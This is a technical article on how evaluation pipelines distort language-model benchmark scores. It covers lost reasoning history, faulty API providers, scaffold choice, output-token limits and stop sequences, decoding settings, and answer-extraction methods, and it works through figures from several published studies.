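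Epoch AI writes that the Chinese company MiniMax found a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and Chat Completions, OpenAI's widely copied format for sending requests to a model. MiniMax (2025) reports the same gap, but for a slightly different comparison. On a test it calls Tau^2, its M2 model scored 87 with the earlier reasoning kept in the history and 64 with that reasoning discarded. It says the root cause is the Chat Completions format, which has no way to pass reasoning back.

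Changing the interface is not always necessary or sufficient to fix the fault. MiniMax has added a reasoning field to its OpenAI-compatible interface, so a format like OpenAI's can work. It also notes that many applications leave the reasoning out even when they use Anthropic's interface, which supports it.

MiniMax's other reported gaps are smaller. Discarding the reasoning lowered the score from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp (a web-search test), from 75.7 to 67.9 on GAIA, and from 72.0 to 66.0 on xBench. On SWE-bench Verified, the score fell only from 69.4 to 67.2, which is about one standard error for a single score on 500 tasks. That pattern fits Chen and colleagues' finding that programming agents can recover their progress from the files. MiniMax has an interest in the result, since it recommends its own service on the same page.

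The fault doesn't show in the model's replies, so the evaluator has to log the requests as well. If the second request of a conversation lacks the reasoning from the first reply, the scaffold has dropped it. The developer's documentation should explain how to return it. Running a few multi-step tasks with and without the earlier reasoning will show whether it matters for that model. Some models may be designed to work without their old reasoning, so the evaluator should follow each developer's instructions.

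### The provider between the evaluator and the model

Most evaluators don't run large models themselves. They send requests to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers. Several providers may offer the same open-weight model. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the provider and averaging four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model, and newly released models fared worse than established ones.

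Some providers cut replies off at a lower output limit than they advertised, and some returned empty or incomplete replies well below the limit. Others enforced rate limits, refusing requests when too many arrived at once. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed. It did this only to show how much the provider matters, and it normally makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes a benchmark score.

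Leaving failed requests out of the average can bias the score, just as counting them as wrong can. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which a model can answer 90%, and 100 hard ones, of which it can answer 70%. Its true score is 80%. Hard questions take longer, and 20 of them hit the provider's time limit. If the model would have solved these at the usual rate for hard questions, it now has 90 + 56 = 146 correct answers. Counting the timeouts as wrong gives 146/200, or 73%. Leaving them out gives 146/180, or 81%, which is too high because the remaining questions are easier on average. Only rerunning the 20 questions with a longer time limit gives a fair result.

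A pipeline can also score an error message as an answer. SecEval limits output to five tokens, but the Azure service through which Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation code saved the error messages as replies, and the extractor searched them for letters from A to D. A few chance matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3% before the team raised the limit.

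Other faults produce replies that look normal. Epoch AI reached gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The setting for how much the model should reason was lost on the way, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high levels. Anyone who trusted that result would conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice or a change of name. They also warn that services like OpenRouter may serve differently quantised versions of a model under one name. Quantisation stores the weights with less numerical precision, which saves memory but may reduce quality.

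The evaluator can easily count the visible faults if the pipeline gives failed requests their own status instead of a score of zero, and can then rerun those requests until none fail. Running a small sample through the developer's own service and comparing both the scores and the lengths of the replies can help reveal the other faults. If the high reasoning setting produces no more tokens than the low one, the setting probably never reached the model. Epoch AI notes that the developer's service may offer weaker data security, so an evaluator with a private test might use public questions for this check. The log should also record the provider, the exact model name and the date.

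### Tools and the choice of scaffold

A model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations itself. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 74% to 38% on MatSciBench when it lost access to tools. MatSciBench has 1,340 university-level problems in materials science, most of which need a numerical answer.

The benchmark's own results make it hard to attribute the whole fall to tools. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested a Python tool only on five models that don't reason at length before answering, and it changed their scores by between −0.1 and +2.7 points. The paper lists no tool condition for o4-mini, which still scored 71.22% on the questions without images and 44.44% on those with images, both above the 38% in the other study. Something else, perhaps the prompt or an output limit, may have differed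 between the two pipelines. The 36-point fall shows how much a score can change with the set-up, but it is a poor estimate of a code tool's effect.

A scaffold can also make a model perform worse by giving it more to do. Zhang and colleagues asked the same five models to look for problems in their answers and then revise them. The revisions made 342 correct answers wrong and corrected only 233 wrong ones. In most of the 342 cases, the model had reported a mistake that didn't exist.

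Scaffolds combine many such choices, including the prompts, the tools and how the history is handled. This helps explain why, according to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators can run every model in a common scaffold or use the best available scaffold for each.

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to allow like-for-like comparison. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and spent about $40,000. They found that only two of the nine benchmarks previously had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold. Epoch AI considers a simple standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually sufficient for comparing models.

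But a common scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. Agents often contain code written for particular models, and different companies' services expect the same settings in different forms. For example, LiteLLM, the software library through which the leaderboard reaches different models, at first didn't support reasoning for GPT-5. Kapoor and colleagues fixed many such bugs, but an evaluator who missed this one would have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage to the other models. A fault in a common scaffold can also affect every model. The team had to discard all its results from one customer-service scaffold because test data had leaked into it, which would have inflated scores.

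The argument for testing each model with its best scaffold is that people will use the model that way. Epoch AI recommends testing with leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the most capable systems can do. The score then measures the model and scaffold together, and may be harder to reproduce because companies keep changing their products.

Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks in the common scaffold and 70% in its own, while model B solves 64% and 65%. B scores higher in the common scaffold, but a buyer who plans to use A in its own scaffold should care more about the comparison where each model uses its own, which A wins. It is best to run and report both comparisons if the evaluator can afford it. Runs on the leaderboard cost about $1.84 on average, so testing an extra scaffold on 500 tasks would cost roughly $900 per model at that rate, though the price per token varied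 more than a hundredfold between models.

A missing or broken tool often leaves error messages in the log, such as a command that doesn't exist or a request that the scaffold rejects because of its format. But if a model never calls a tool that the task requires, the log may show no error. When every model fails a task at the same step, the cause is more likely to be the environment than the models. Before the run, the evaluator should call each tool from a short script and check the result, then try a few tasks with every model. If a model does much better on those tasks with a second scaffold, that suggests the first one was limiting its performance. The evaluator can then repair the first scaffold and regenerate the outputs, or limit the claim to what the model can do with that scaffold.

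## Letting the model finish: output limits and stop rules

A reasoning model writes out its working before it states an answer, and both usually count against the same token budget. The working may take a few hundred tokens on a simple sum and many thousands on a competition problem. If the budget runs out before the model answers, the response is cut off and the grader usually marks it wrong.

*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how output limits lower scores on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. It tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model whose long reasoning can be turned on or off. With a limit of 512 tokens, the model solved 93.1% of the problems when it answered directly and 56.9% when it reasoned first. Direct answers averaged 152 tokens, while reasoned ones averaged 460 even though the limit cut most of them short. At 2,048 tokens the two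 modes scored about the same, so the reasoning was sound and mostly needed more tokens.

### Where the points go

The score at a budget of b tokens splits into two parts:

Acc(b) = F(b) · a_c + (1 − F(b)) · a_t

F(b) is the share of responses that finish within the budget, a_c is the accuracy of the finished responses, and a_t is the accuracy of the cut ones. On GSM8K at 512 tokens, 37.4% of the responses finished. Of those, 99.0% were correct, compared with 31.8% of the cut ones:

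0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The formula is true of any test, so its agreement with the measured score proves nothing. It is useful because it shows where the failures are and a small trial can estimate its terms. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 50 problems and used each to predict the full scores at several budgets. The typical error was about 3.5 points.

Nearly a third of the cut responses were correct because, when the extractor found no marked answer, it took the last number in the text, which is sometimes right even in half-finished working. The team reports that without such fallbacks the whole score would have been below 6%. Finished responses alone contributed 37 points, so the fallback must have found the answers in most of those too. The value of a_t therefore depends on the extractor and the definition of "finished" as well as on the model. Here "finished"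 meant using less than 95% of the budget, so the roughly 4% of responses that ended between that threshold and the limit count as cut.

Unfinished working can still contain evidence. On 106 of the harder problems from MATH-500, a set of competition questions, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off every response that used long reasoning, and only 10.4% earned credit. Nie and colleagues then gave the unfinished working back to the same model, with long reasoning switched off and a separate token budget for answering, and it got 35.8% right. This is a reasonable remedy when a larger budget isn't possible, but every model in a comparison needs the same second pass, and the report should mention it.

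### Long-winded models and hard problems lose most

A token limit rarely affects all models equally. With a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer relative of Qwen3-8B, solved 95.5% of GSM8K when it answered directly. With reasoning on, it scored 18.4%, because only 0.7% of its responses finished. An evaluator who tested both models with reasoning on would put Qwen3-8B 38 points ahead.

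Harder problems also take more tokens to solve. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 81.4% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 21.6% of the hardest. Part of that gap would remain under any limit. But with a limit of 512 tokens, it solved only 11.6% of the easiest problems, so the shorter limit caused most of its failures on those problems.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran the most systematic test, in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*. They tested four open-weight models on 2,017 questions from three benchmarks at seven budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs. The table shows the leading model and its score at four of the budgets.

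| Token budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | Llama-3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama-3 8B, 7.1% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 49.4% | Llama-3 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3% | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

The leading model changes with the token limit on all three benchmarks, though some leads are small enough to be due to chance, including those at 4,096 tokens on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model leads at 512 tokens with 21.2%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. The ranking at that limit therefore mostly reflects which model reaches an answer soonest.

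Even a 4,096-token output limit was too low for Qwen-3 32B, which reached it on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Llama-3.3 70B reached it on 0.5%. Because responses cut off at the limit counted as wrong, Qwen could not have scored more than 40.3% on that test, regardless of its ability in science.

Unequal output limits can make a comparison unfair even when average response lengths are similar. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason more briefly beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 54.4% on four maths benchmarks, with average lengths of 1,476 and 1,586 tokens. But the small model could write up to 8,192 tokens, while the commercial models and large open ones seem mostly to have had a limit of about 2,000. On AIME, a competition for strong school students, Kimi K2 scored 0.0% with an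 average length of exactly 2,048 tokens. If that was the limit, it cut off every response. The result supports the claim that the training saves tokens, but it is weak evidence that the small model is better at maths than Gemini.

The same output limit can also be stricter on some services than on others, because some count a model's hidden reasoning towards it and others may not. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) limited four models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they normally used. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of AIME problems right when it reasoned and 53% when told to answer without reasoning. Grok 4.1 still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

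The output limit may explain both results that led Su and colleagues to suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads a model and that Grok is unusually robust. A response that stops before stating an answer scores zero whether or not the reasoning misled the model. The limit may never have applied to Grok's hidden reasoning. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a related Grok model averaged 9,361 tokens on AIME, while no other commercial model averaged more than 2,039. An evaluator can check whether the limit applied by comparing it with the token counts that the service reports.

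### Why finished responses can't stand in for the rest

Dropping the cut-off responses and scoring only the finished ones usually makes the score too high, because a model tends to finish early on problems that are easy for it.

Let p be the accuracy that the model would reach with unlimited room, and p_cut the accuracy that the cut responses would have reached if they had continued. Then p = F · a_c + (1 − F) · p_cut, and the error from scoring only finished responses is

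a_c − p = (1 − F) · (a_c − p_cut)

The error disappears only if no responses were cut off or if the cut-off responses would have been right as often as the finished ones. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K is roughly 93% when it has enough tokens to finish. Scoring only the responses that finished within 512 tokens gives 99%, about 6 points too high. The formula then implies that about 90% of the cut-off responses would have been right, although only 31.8% of them got credit.

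A smaller token budget makes the bias worse. At 256 tokens, only 1.4% of the responses (about 18 of 1,319) finished, and all of them were correct. A finished-only score would be 100%, while the ordinary score was 18.0%.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson acknowledge this bias and add a stricter comparison that uses only the questions all four models finished. This scores every model on the same questions, but they are still the easy ones. On GPQA-Diamond at 4,096 tokens, all four models finished 71 of the 198 questions. GPT-OSS scored 85.9% on those 71 and 51.0% on the full set.

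The choice of which questions to score can also change which model ranks first. On MATH-500 at the same budget, GPT-OSS led on the full set, but Qwen-3 32B led on the questions that every model finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson treat the first result as measuring the ability to answer within the budget and the second as measuring the ability to answer given enough tokens. The full set does measure the first ability, but the shared questions are a poor measure of the second because they leave out the problems that need the most tokens. A run with a larger budget would measure it properly.

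### When a larger budget lowers the score

Raising the output limit usually helps, but some answers get worse. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found 1,193 pairs of runs in which a model answered a question correctly under a smaller limit and wrongly under a larger one, even though it finished both times. They attribute this to overthinking, in which extra reasoning leads a model away from a correct answer.

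That explanation doesn't fit how a limit works. The limit only cuts off responses that reach it, and the model normally isn't told what it is. These tests used a temperature of zero, so the model was supposed to pick the most likely token at every step. A response that finishes in 400 tokens under a limit of 512 should be the same under a limit of 4,096. When two finished responses differ, something else probably changed, such as the provider's hardware or software.

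The study used commercial services and lists three different providers for Llama-3 8B, which accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs. The number of providers can't be the full explanation, since Qwen-3 32B had two and accounts for only 78. Running each question twice under the same limit would show how many reversals happen without a change in the limit. Counting the finished pairs that went from wrong to right would also help, because random variation should produce many of those too. The effect on total scores was small. Llama-3 8B fell from 68.7% on GSM8K at 1,024 tokens to 67.0% at 4,096, and each score has a margin of error of more than 2.5 points.

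Raising the limit can still turn a correct mark into an incorrect one when the smaller limit had cut off the response. The extractor may have credited, partly by luck, a number in the unfinished working that the model then discards when it can write more.

Overthinking is easier to show when a model is made to continue after it would have stopped. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Ghosal and colleagues, in which the extra reasoning lowered accuracy and made the answers more scattered. Evaluators should therefore be wary of instructions or software that push a model to use up its budget, though a high output limit does not carry the same risk.

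### Stop sequences

A stop sequence is text that ends the response as soon as the model writes it. RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions, uses a line break. This works for a model that answers on the first line, and it avoids generating unneeded text after the answer. But Qwen3.6 writes a line break near the start of its reasoning. The software stopped it there, before it had answered, and stored an empty response, so the model scored 0.0% on all five tasks.

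Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the model to finish reasoning, and stripped out the reasoning before extracting the answer. Qwen3.6 then averaged 85.9%, with task scores from 81.4% to 90.1%. None of the other nine models had lost its score this way, so the fault had made one of the better models look like the worst.

Counting the responses that hit the token limit would not reveal this fault, because the responses ended long before the limit. Many services also give the same finish reason for a stop sequence as for a natural ending. The best sign is a large number of empty or very short responses from a model that normally writes at length. If another program needs only the first line, the evaluator can save the full response and cut the text after the run.

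Counting truncated responses would also have missed the five-token limit that caused GPT-5.4's 0.3% score on SecEval. The service rejected every request, so the model produced no output to truncate.

### Decoding settings

Decoding settings such as temperature control how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model assigns. Two other common settings narrow the choice. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

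CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, but its code sets none of them. When Berriche and colleagues switched to the paper's settings, Primus-Merged's score rose by 40 points, a net gain of 200 correct answers on 500 questions. The marks changed on 274 questions, so about 237 must have gone from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. With random sampling, the model more often answered the question instead of continuing the instructions, but it had hardly become more knowledgeable.

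Decoding settings can also change how many tokens a response needs. In a trial by Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered 200 GSM8K problems directly with a 256-token limit. At a temperature of zero, 92.0% of the responses finished and 89.0% were correct. At 0.7, 55.0% finished and 62.0% were correct, and the average length rose from 140 to 216 tokens. The effect is surprisingly large for a modest change in temperature and comes from a single small trial, but it is still a reason to check again for cut-off responses after changing the decoding settings.

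The evaluator should write these settings into the code, because software defaults differ and can change. If the benchmark doesn't specify these settings, the model developer's recommended values are a sensible choice.

### Choosing a limit and checking it

Token use grows more slowly than the output limit, because the model can stop before reaching it. When Nie and colleagues quadrupled the limit on GSM8K from 512 to 2,048 tokens, the average length of a reasoned response rose by about 60%, from 460 to 744 tokens.

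An evaluator can also use a single run at a high limit to work out the scores at lower ones. Since a limit normally has no effect on the text before the cut, the evaluator can trim the stored responses to 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and score them again. Repeating this at many lengths gives the budget curve, which plots score against the number of tokens allowed. Guedes de Souza and Panisson could in principle have got the results for all seven of their budgets from the 8,068 runs at the highest one. Trimming would also have removed the differences between repeated runs that make their reversals hard to interpret. Trimming can't give scores for limits higher than the one used, because the model never wrote the text past the cut. It is also unreliable if the model is told its limit and adjusts its response to fit.

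To check whether the output limit is high enough, the evaluator should first count the responses it cuts off. Response lengths that cluster at or just below the limit also suggest that it is too low, as does an average length close to it. Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and its responses averaged 7,252. When they doubled the limit, the average rose to 10,009 and the score rose from 36.8% to 46.5%.

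Counts of cut-off responses should be separate for each model and dataset. Althoubi warns that a pooled figure hides where the limit matters. For example, if a limit cuts off none of the responses to 900 easy questions and 60% of the responses to 100 hard ones, the overall rate is only 6%.

Some cut responses are real failures. On CyberMetric, Gemma-4 repeated the prompt's placeholder until its tokens ran out, and a larger budget would only have bought more repetition. Reading the last few lines of some cut responses is usually enough to tell a model that is still making progress from one stuck in a loop. (A language model used as a grader can run out of tokens too, so its limit needs the same check.)

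When the limit was too low, rerunning only the cut responses at a higher limit can bias the score. With random sampling, the model gets a second draw only on the questions where its first response was long. If short responses are more often correct, the score will be slightly too high. It is cleaner to continue each cut response from where it stopped, if the service allows that, or to rerun every question at the higher limit.

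### Budget curves for agents

A model answering a single question normally stops on its own. As the budget grows, F(b) approaches 100% and the curve levels off, so the evaluator can tell when the limit no longer matters. But an agent that fails at one approach can try another, and may keep finding uses for more tokens.

The logarithmic growth in the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks is an example. If s(b) is the average progress with a budget of b tokens, then over the range tested

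s(b) ≈ s(b₀) + k · log₁₀(b / b₀)

where b₀ is some reference budget and k is the gain from a tenfold increase. Suppose that an agent completes 8 steps of a task with 10 million tokens and 14 steps with 100 million, so that k is 6. Each doubling then adds about 1.8 steps. The first doubling costs 10 million extra tokens, and the one from 50 to 100 million costs 50 million for the same gain. On an ordinary graph the curve seems to flatten, and an evaluator could easily conclude that the agent was near its limit. With tokens on a logarithmic axis, the same results form a straight line and show no sign of a ceiling.

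If progress was still rising at the largest budget tested, the budget was probably holding the score down. But the line doesn't justify predicting the score at ten times that budget. It has to flatten eventually, because a task has only so many steps, and it might flatten sooner if the agent meets a step that it can't do with any number of tokens.

A pass-or-fail score can hide this trend. An agent that completes 8 steps of a 20-step task and one that completes 14 both score zero, so the curve stays flat until the budget is large enough for some runs to finish. Where a task has natural milestones, the log should record how many tokens the agent has used when it reaches each one. One long run then shows how far the agent would have got on any smaller budget, again provided that the agent doesn't know how much it has left.

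Agents stop when they run out of tokens, reach a turn or time limit, or decide to submit or give up. The log should record why each run ended. If most of the failed runs ended at a limit, raising that limit might change the result. An agent that gives up with most of its tokens unused probably needs a different prompt or scaffold, or can't do the task.

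## Extracting the answer from the text

Even a complete response may give its answer only as a single letter somewhere in two pages of reasoning, and an extractor has to find that letter before grading. Alternatively, the pipeline can ignore the text and infer the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each option. Switching between these methods can change a score by tens of points.

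### Pattern matching

The simplest extractor is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. For example, `Answer: ([A-D])` searches for "Answer:", a space and a capital letter from A to D, and returns the letter. On the question about the planet with the shortest year, where option B is Mercury, it misses all three of these correct replies:

- `The correct answer is B.`
- `**Answer:** B` (the asterisks set the word in bold)
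- `Answer: Mercury`

The pattern can also return a letter that the model never chose. If a question about metals lists copper as option A, the pattern extracts C from the reply "Answer: Copper". Requiring the letter to stand alone would fix that case.

Evaluators usually add patterns to cover more wordings. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, wrote 18 after looking at sample responses, then applied the patterns in order and kept the first match. But looser patterns pick up more text that isn't the answer. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested a rule that takes the last standalone capital letter. In one response, it returned the C from a unit of measurement. They also warn that patterns built around the phrase "correct answer" can fail when a question asks which statement is not correct.

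The extractor also needs a rule about where to look. One CTI-Bench task asks for a CVSS vector, a string of codes that describes how severe a software vulnerability is. CTI-Bench's extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the response, while the one in AthenaBench, a similar benchmark, reads only the final line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same stored responses. The results differed for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one rule found a vector. They never differed for GPT-5.4's responses, but they differed for 96.5% of Primus-Merged's, because that model tends to give its vector and then keep writing about something else.

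Extraction patterns can also favour some languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined an extractor for MGSM, a multilingual set of school maths problems. The extractor treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it would read "2.000", the German way of writing two thousand, as 2.

### Probabilities instead of text

To use first-token probability, the evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:" and picks the option letter that the model rates most likely to come next:

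ĉ = argmax P(c | question, options, "Answer:"), for c in {A, B, C, D}

This method takes little compute, since the model writes nothing, and it never produces an invalid response. But the letter it selects may be one the model was very unlikely to write. If the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "The", 0.04 to B and 0.02 to each other letter, the method records B. The model also can't reason before it answers. Some services don't reveal the probabilities, so Berriche and colleagues couldn't use the method on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

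The evaluator can instead compute the probability of each option's full text, which doesn't require the model to connect an answer with its letter. The log-probability of an option with tokens w₁ to w_L is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

log P(option) = Σ log P(w_t | question, w₁ … w_{t−1})

Scoring each option by its total log-probability favours short options, because every extra token lowers the total. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length, but it can change which option scores highest. Suppose option A is a single token with probability 0.10, and option B has four tokens with probability 0.5 each, for a joint probability of 0.0625. A has the higher total (−2.30 against −2.77), but B has the higher average per token (−0.69 against −2.30). The evaluator has to choose one of these rules before seeing the scores.

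### How well extractors agree with people

The remaining method uses a second language model to extract the answer from the response. This can handle wordings that nobody anticipated. Molfese and colleagues compared two sizes of xFinder, a model trained for this task, with their 18 patterns and with first-token probability.

They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions, with four kinds of prompt. Four people read a sample of 1,000 responses and recorded the intended answer to each question or "No valid answer". The table shows how well each method agreed with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement.

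| Method | Free reply | Step-by-step reasoning | Required format | Worked examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| First-token probability | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the prompt fixes the format, pattern matching does almost as well as xFinder. When the model reasons step by step, pattern matching falls 12.7 points short of human agreement, compared with 7.3 for the larger xFinder. Misreading explains only part of the low figure for first-token probability, because a model forced to answer at once may choose a different option than it would in a full reply.

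Molfese and colleagues conclude that patterns and first-token probabilities often underestimate what models can do. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) directly measured how many points models lose this way, which kappa doesn't show. They asked 36 open-weight models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer, then compared scores from patterns with the verdicts of a large language model. People checked a sample of those verdicts and agreed with 97.5%.

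On free-form maths problems, patterns lowered the score of Llama-3 70B by 30.4 points, of which 29.0 came from responses where they found no answer. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points and fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models, but only 0.5 of those points came from responses with no match. The rest came from responses where the pattern returned text that did not match the reference, such as "B. Mercury" instead of "B". A count of invalid responses would therefore have missed nearly all of that loss. Gemma-3 27B, by contrast, gained 0.1 points. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) found the same selective loss on MMLU, an older version of the same test. Gemma-3 27B ranked above Qwen-3 32B with patterns, but below it with either human readers or a model judge.

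More capable models still have this problem. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, using a scorer that compares answers line by line, so one extra line can misalign all the answers after it. After they added a script to clean up the answers, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 61.0 to 75.1 on a 100-point scale and GLM-5.2 rose from 30.5 to 45.0. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 52.2 and lost its lead over Gemini 3.6 Flash, which rose from 49.6 to 56.4. The test had only 14 tasks, so the scores are imprecise, but both sets of scores come from the same responses.

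### When the extractor supplies the answer

When xFinder disagreed with the human readers, it had usually returned a letter where they had written "No valid answer". One response included the reasoning that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Others included arguments for several options in turn.

Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 test cases of each kind. The larger xFinder flagged only 1.9% of the contradictory responses and 10.9% of those with several answers, and the smaller one flagged less than 1% of either. But it is debatable whether contradictory responses should be flagged. An evaluator could reasonably hold a model to its stated final answer, and "Africa" would then be a valid but wrong answer.

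An extractor that answers the question itself is harder to excuse. Molfese and colleagues tested for this with ambiguous responses that committed to no option. Given one version of these responses on MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder returned a letter for 58.9% of them, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. About 40% of the responses would therefore have been marked correct, although the model never gave an answer. Given another version, the smaller xFinder returned a letter for 96.9% of the responses, but only 23.1% of those letters were correct, about the same as random guessing. The responses were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the rates in an ordinary evaluation should be much lower.

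A capable extractor is therefore riskier in this respect than a weak one. Its additions look like correct answers, and they raise the score most for models with the least clear responses.

### Strict formats and room to reason

A strict format makes extraction more reliable, but it can make the answers worse. Measured with xFinder, the eight models scored 1.7 points higher on MMLU-Redux when they could reply freely than when they had to use a set format. The gap was 2.5 points in science, technology and mathematics. The prompt format made little difference on humanities questions, probably because they depend more on recalling facts.

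Those gaps are small compared with the extraction errors, and the experiment's design could distort them in either direction. The 512-token limit may have cut off some of the reasoning and reduced the benefit of a free reply, while xFinder may have exaggerated the benefit by supplying answers that some free replies lacked.

In the linguistics challenge, outside teams entered small models that had to finish within 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Thirty-three teams tried step-by-step reasoning, but it lowered scores on average, and none of the top six kept it. According to Sánchez and colleagues, the reasoning used up time and made the answers harder to extract.

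A common compromise is to let the model reason freely and require a fixed format only in the last line. This works if the model complies, but Llama-3 70B got the format wrong on more than 60% of the maths problems in the test by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.

### Asking the model to answer again

Jo and colleagues compared five extraction rules on three sizes of Qwen3 and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, all of which reason at length. The rules ranged from matching an exact phrase such as "The answer is" to taking the last standalone capital letter. On MMLU, the smallest Qwen3 model ranked first of the three under the exact-phrase rule. Under a rule that accepted more variations of the phrase, the 14-billion-parameter model ranked first and the smallest ranked last.

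The effect was larger on GSM8K, the school maths test. With one extraction rule from a widely used evaluation toolkit, Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% and the much smaller R1-Qwen3-8B scored 85.1%. When the prompt specified a particular format and the extractor matched that format, the scores were 93.5% and 85.8%.

As a remedy, Jo and colleagues propose Answer Regeneration, which resembles the second pass that Nie and colleagues used on unfinished reasoning. The evaluator returns the question and the reasoning to the model, adds "Answer:" and switches reasoning off. The new reply is short, so the evaluator can extract the answer with a simple pattern, or can instead compare the probabilities of the option letters. On MMLU, every model scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher with this method than with the best of the five rules. The method also ranked the three Qwen3 models by size. Jo and colleagues take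 this as a sign of accuracy, but it is weak evidence because a method that wrongly favoured large models would produce the same order.

Better evidence for the method comes from 300 responses where it disagreed with the best rule. People read the reasoning to find the intended answer, and they chose the regenerated answer far more often than the extracted one. In a similar check on GSM8K, however, the regenerated answer was correct in only 16.3% of the disagreements and the extracted one in 6.1%, so neither was right in more than three-quarters of them.

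Regeneration also adds a second attempt at the question, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the new answer can differ from the one the model stated. In their results, R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% on MMLU when it finished its own reasoning and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, finished it. Qwen3-8B may have recovered answers that R1-Llama-8B had reached but expressed badly, or it may have corrected some of R1-Llama-8B's mistakes. Jo and colleagues recommend that each model regenerate its own answers, which at least keeps another model's abilities out of the score.

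### No neutral method

RedSage-Bench, the set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions, computes three scores from each model's responses, none of which is designated as official. Exact match requires the whole response to be the correct answer, prefix match requires the response to begin with it, and the third score uses a pattern. Berriche and colleagues compared these scores with option probability and with their standardised pipeline, which used newly generated responses. The table shows the results, in per cent, for six of the ten models.

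| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern | Option probability | Standardised pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 75.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 84.7 |

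Primus-Merged usually gave the correct letter first and then continued in prose, so the same responses scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match.

Choosing between generated text and option probabilities is harder. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% from its text and 86.6% from option probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2% respectively. Qwen3.6 therefore leads by 40 points on text alone and Gemma-4 leads by 27 points on probabilities alone, but the two are almost level in the standardised pipeline.

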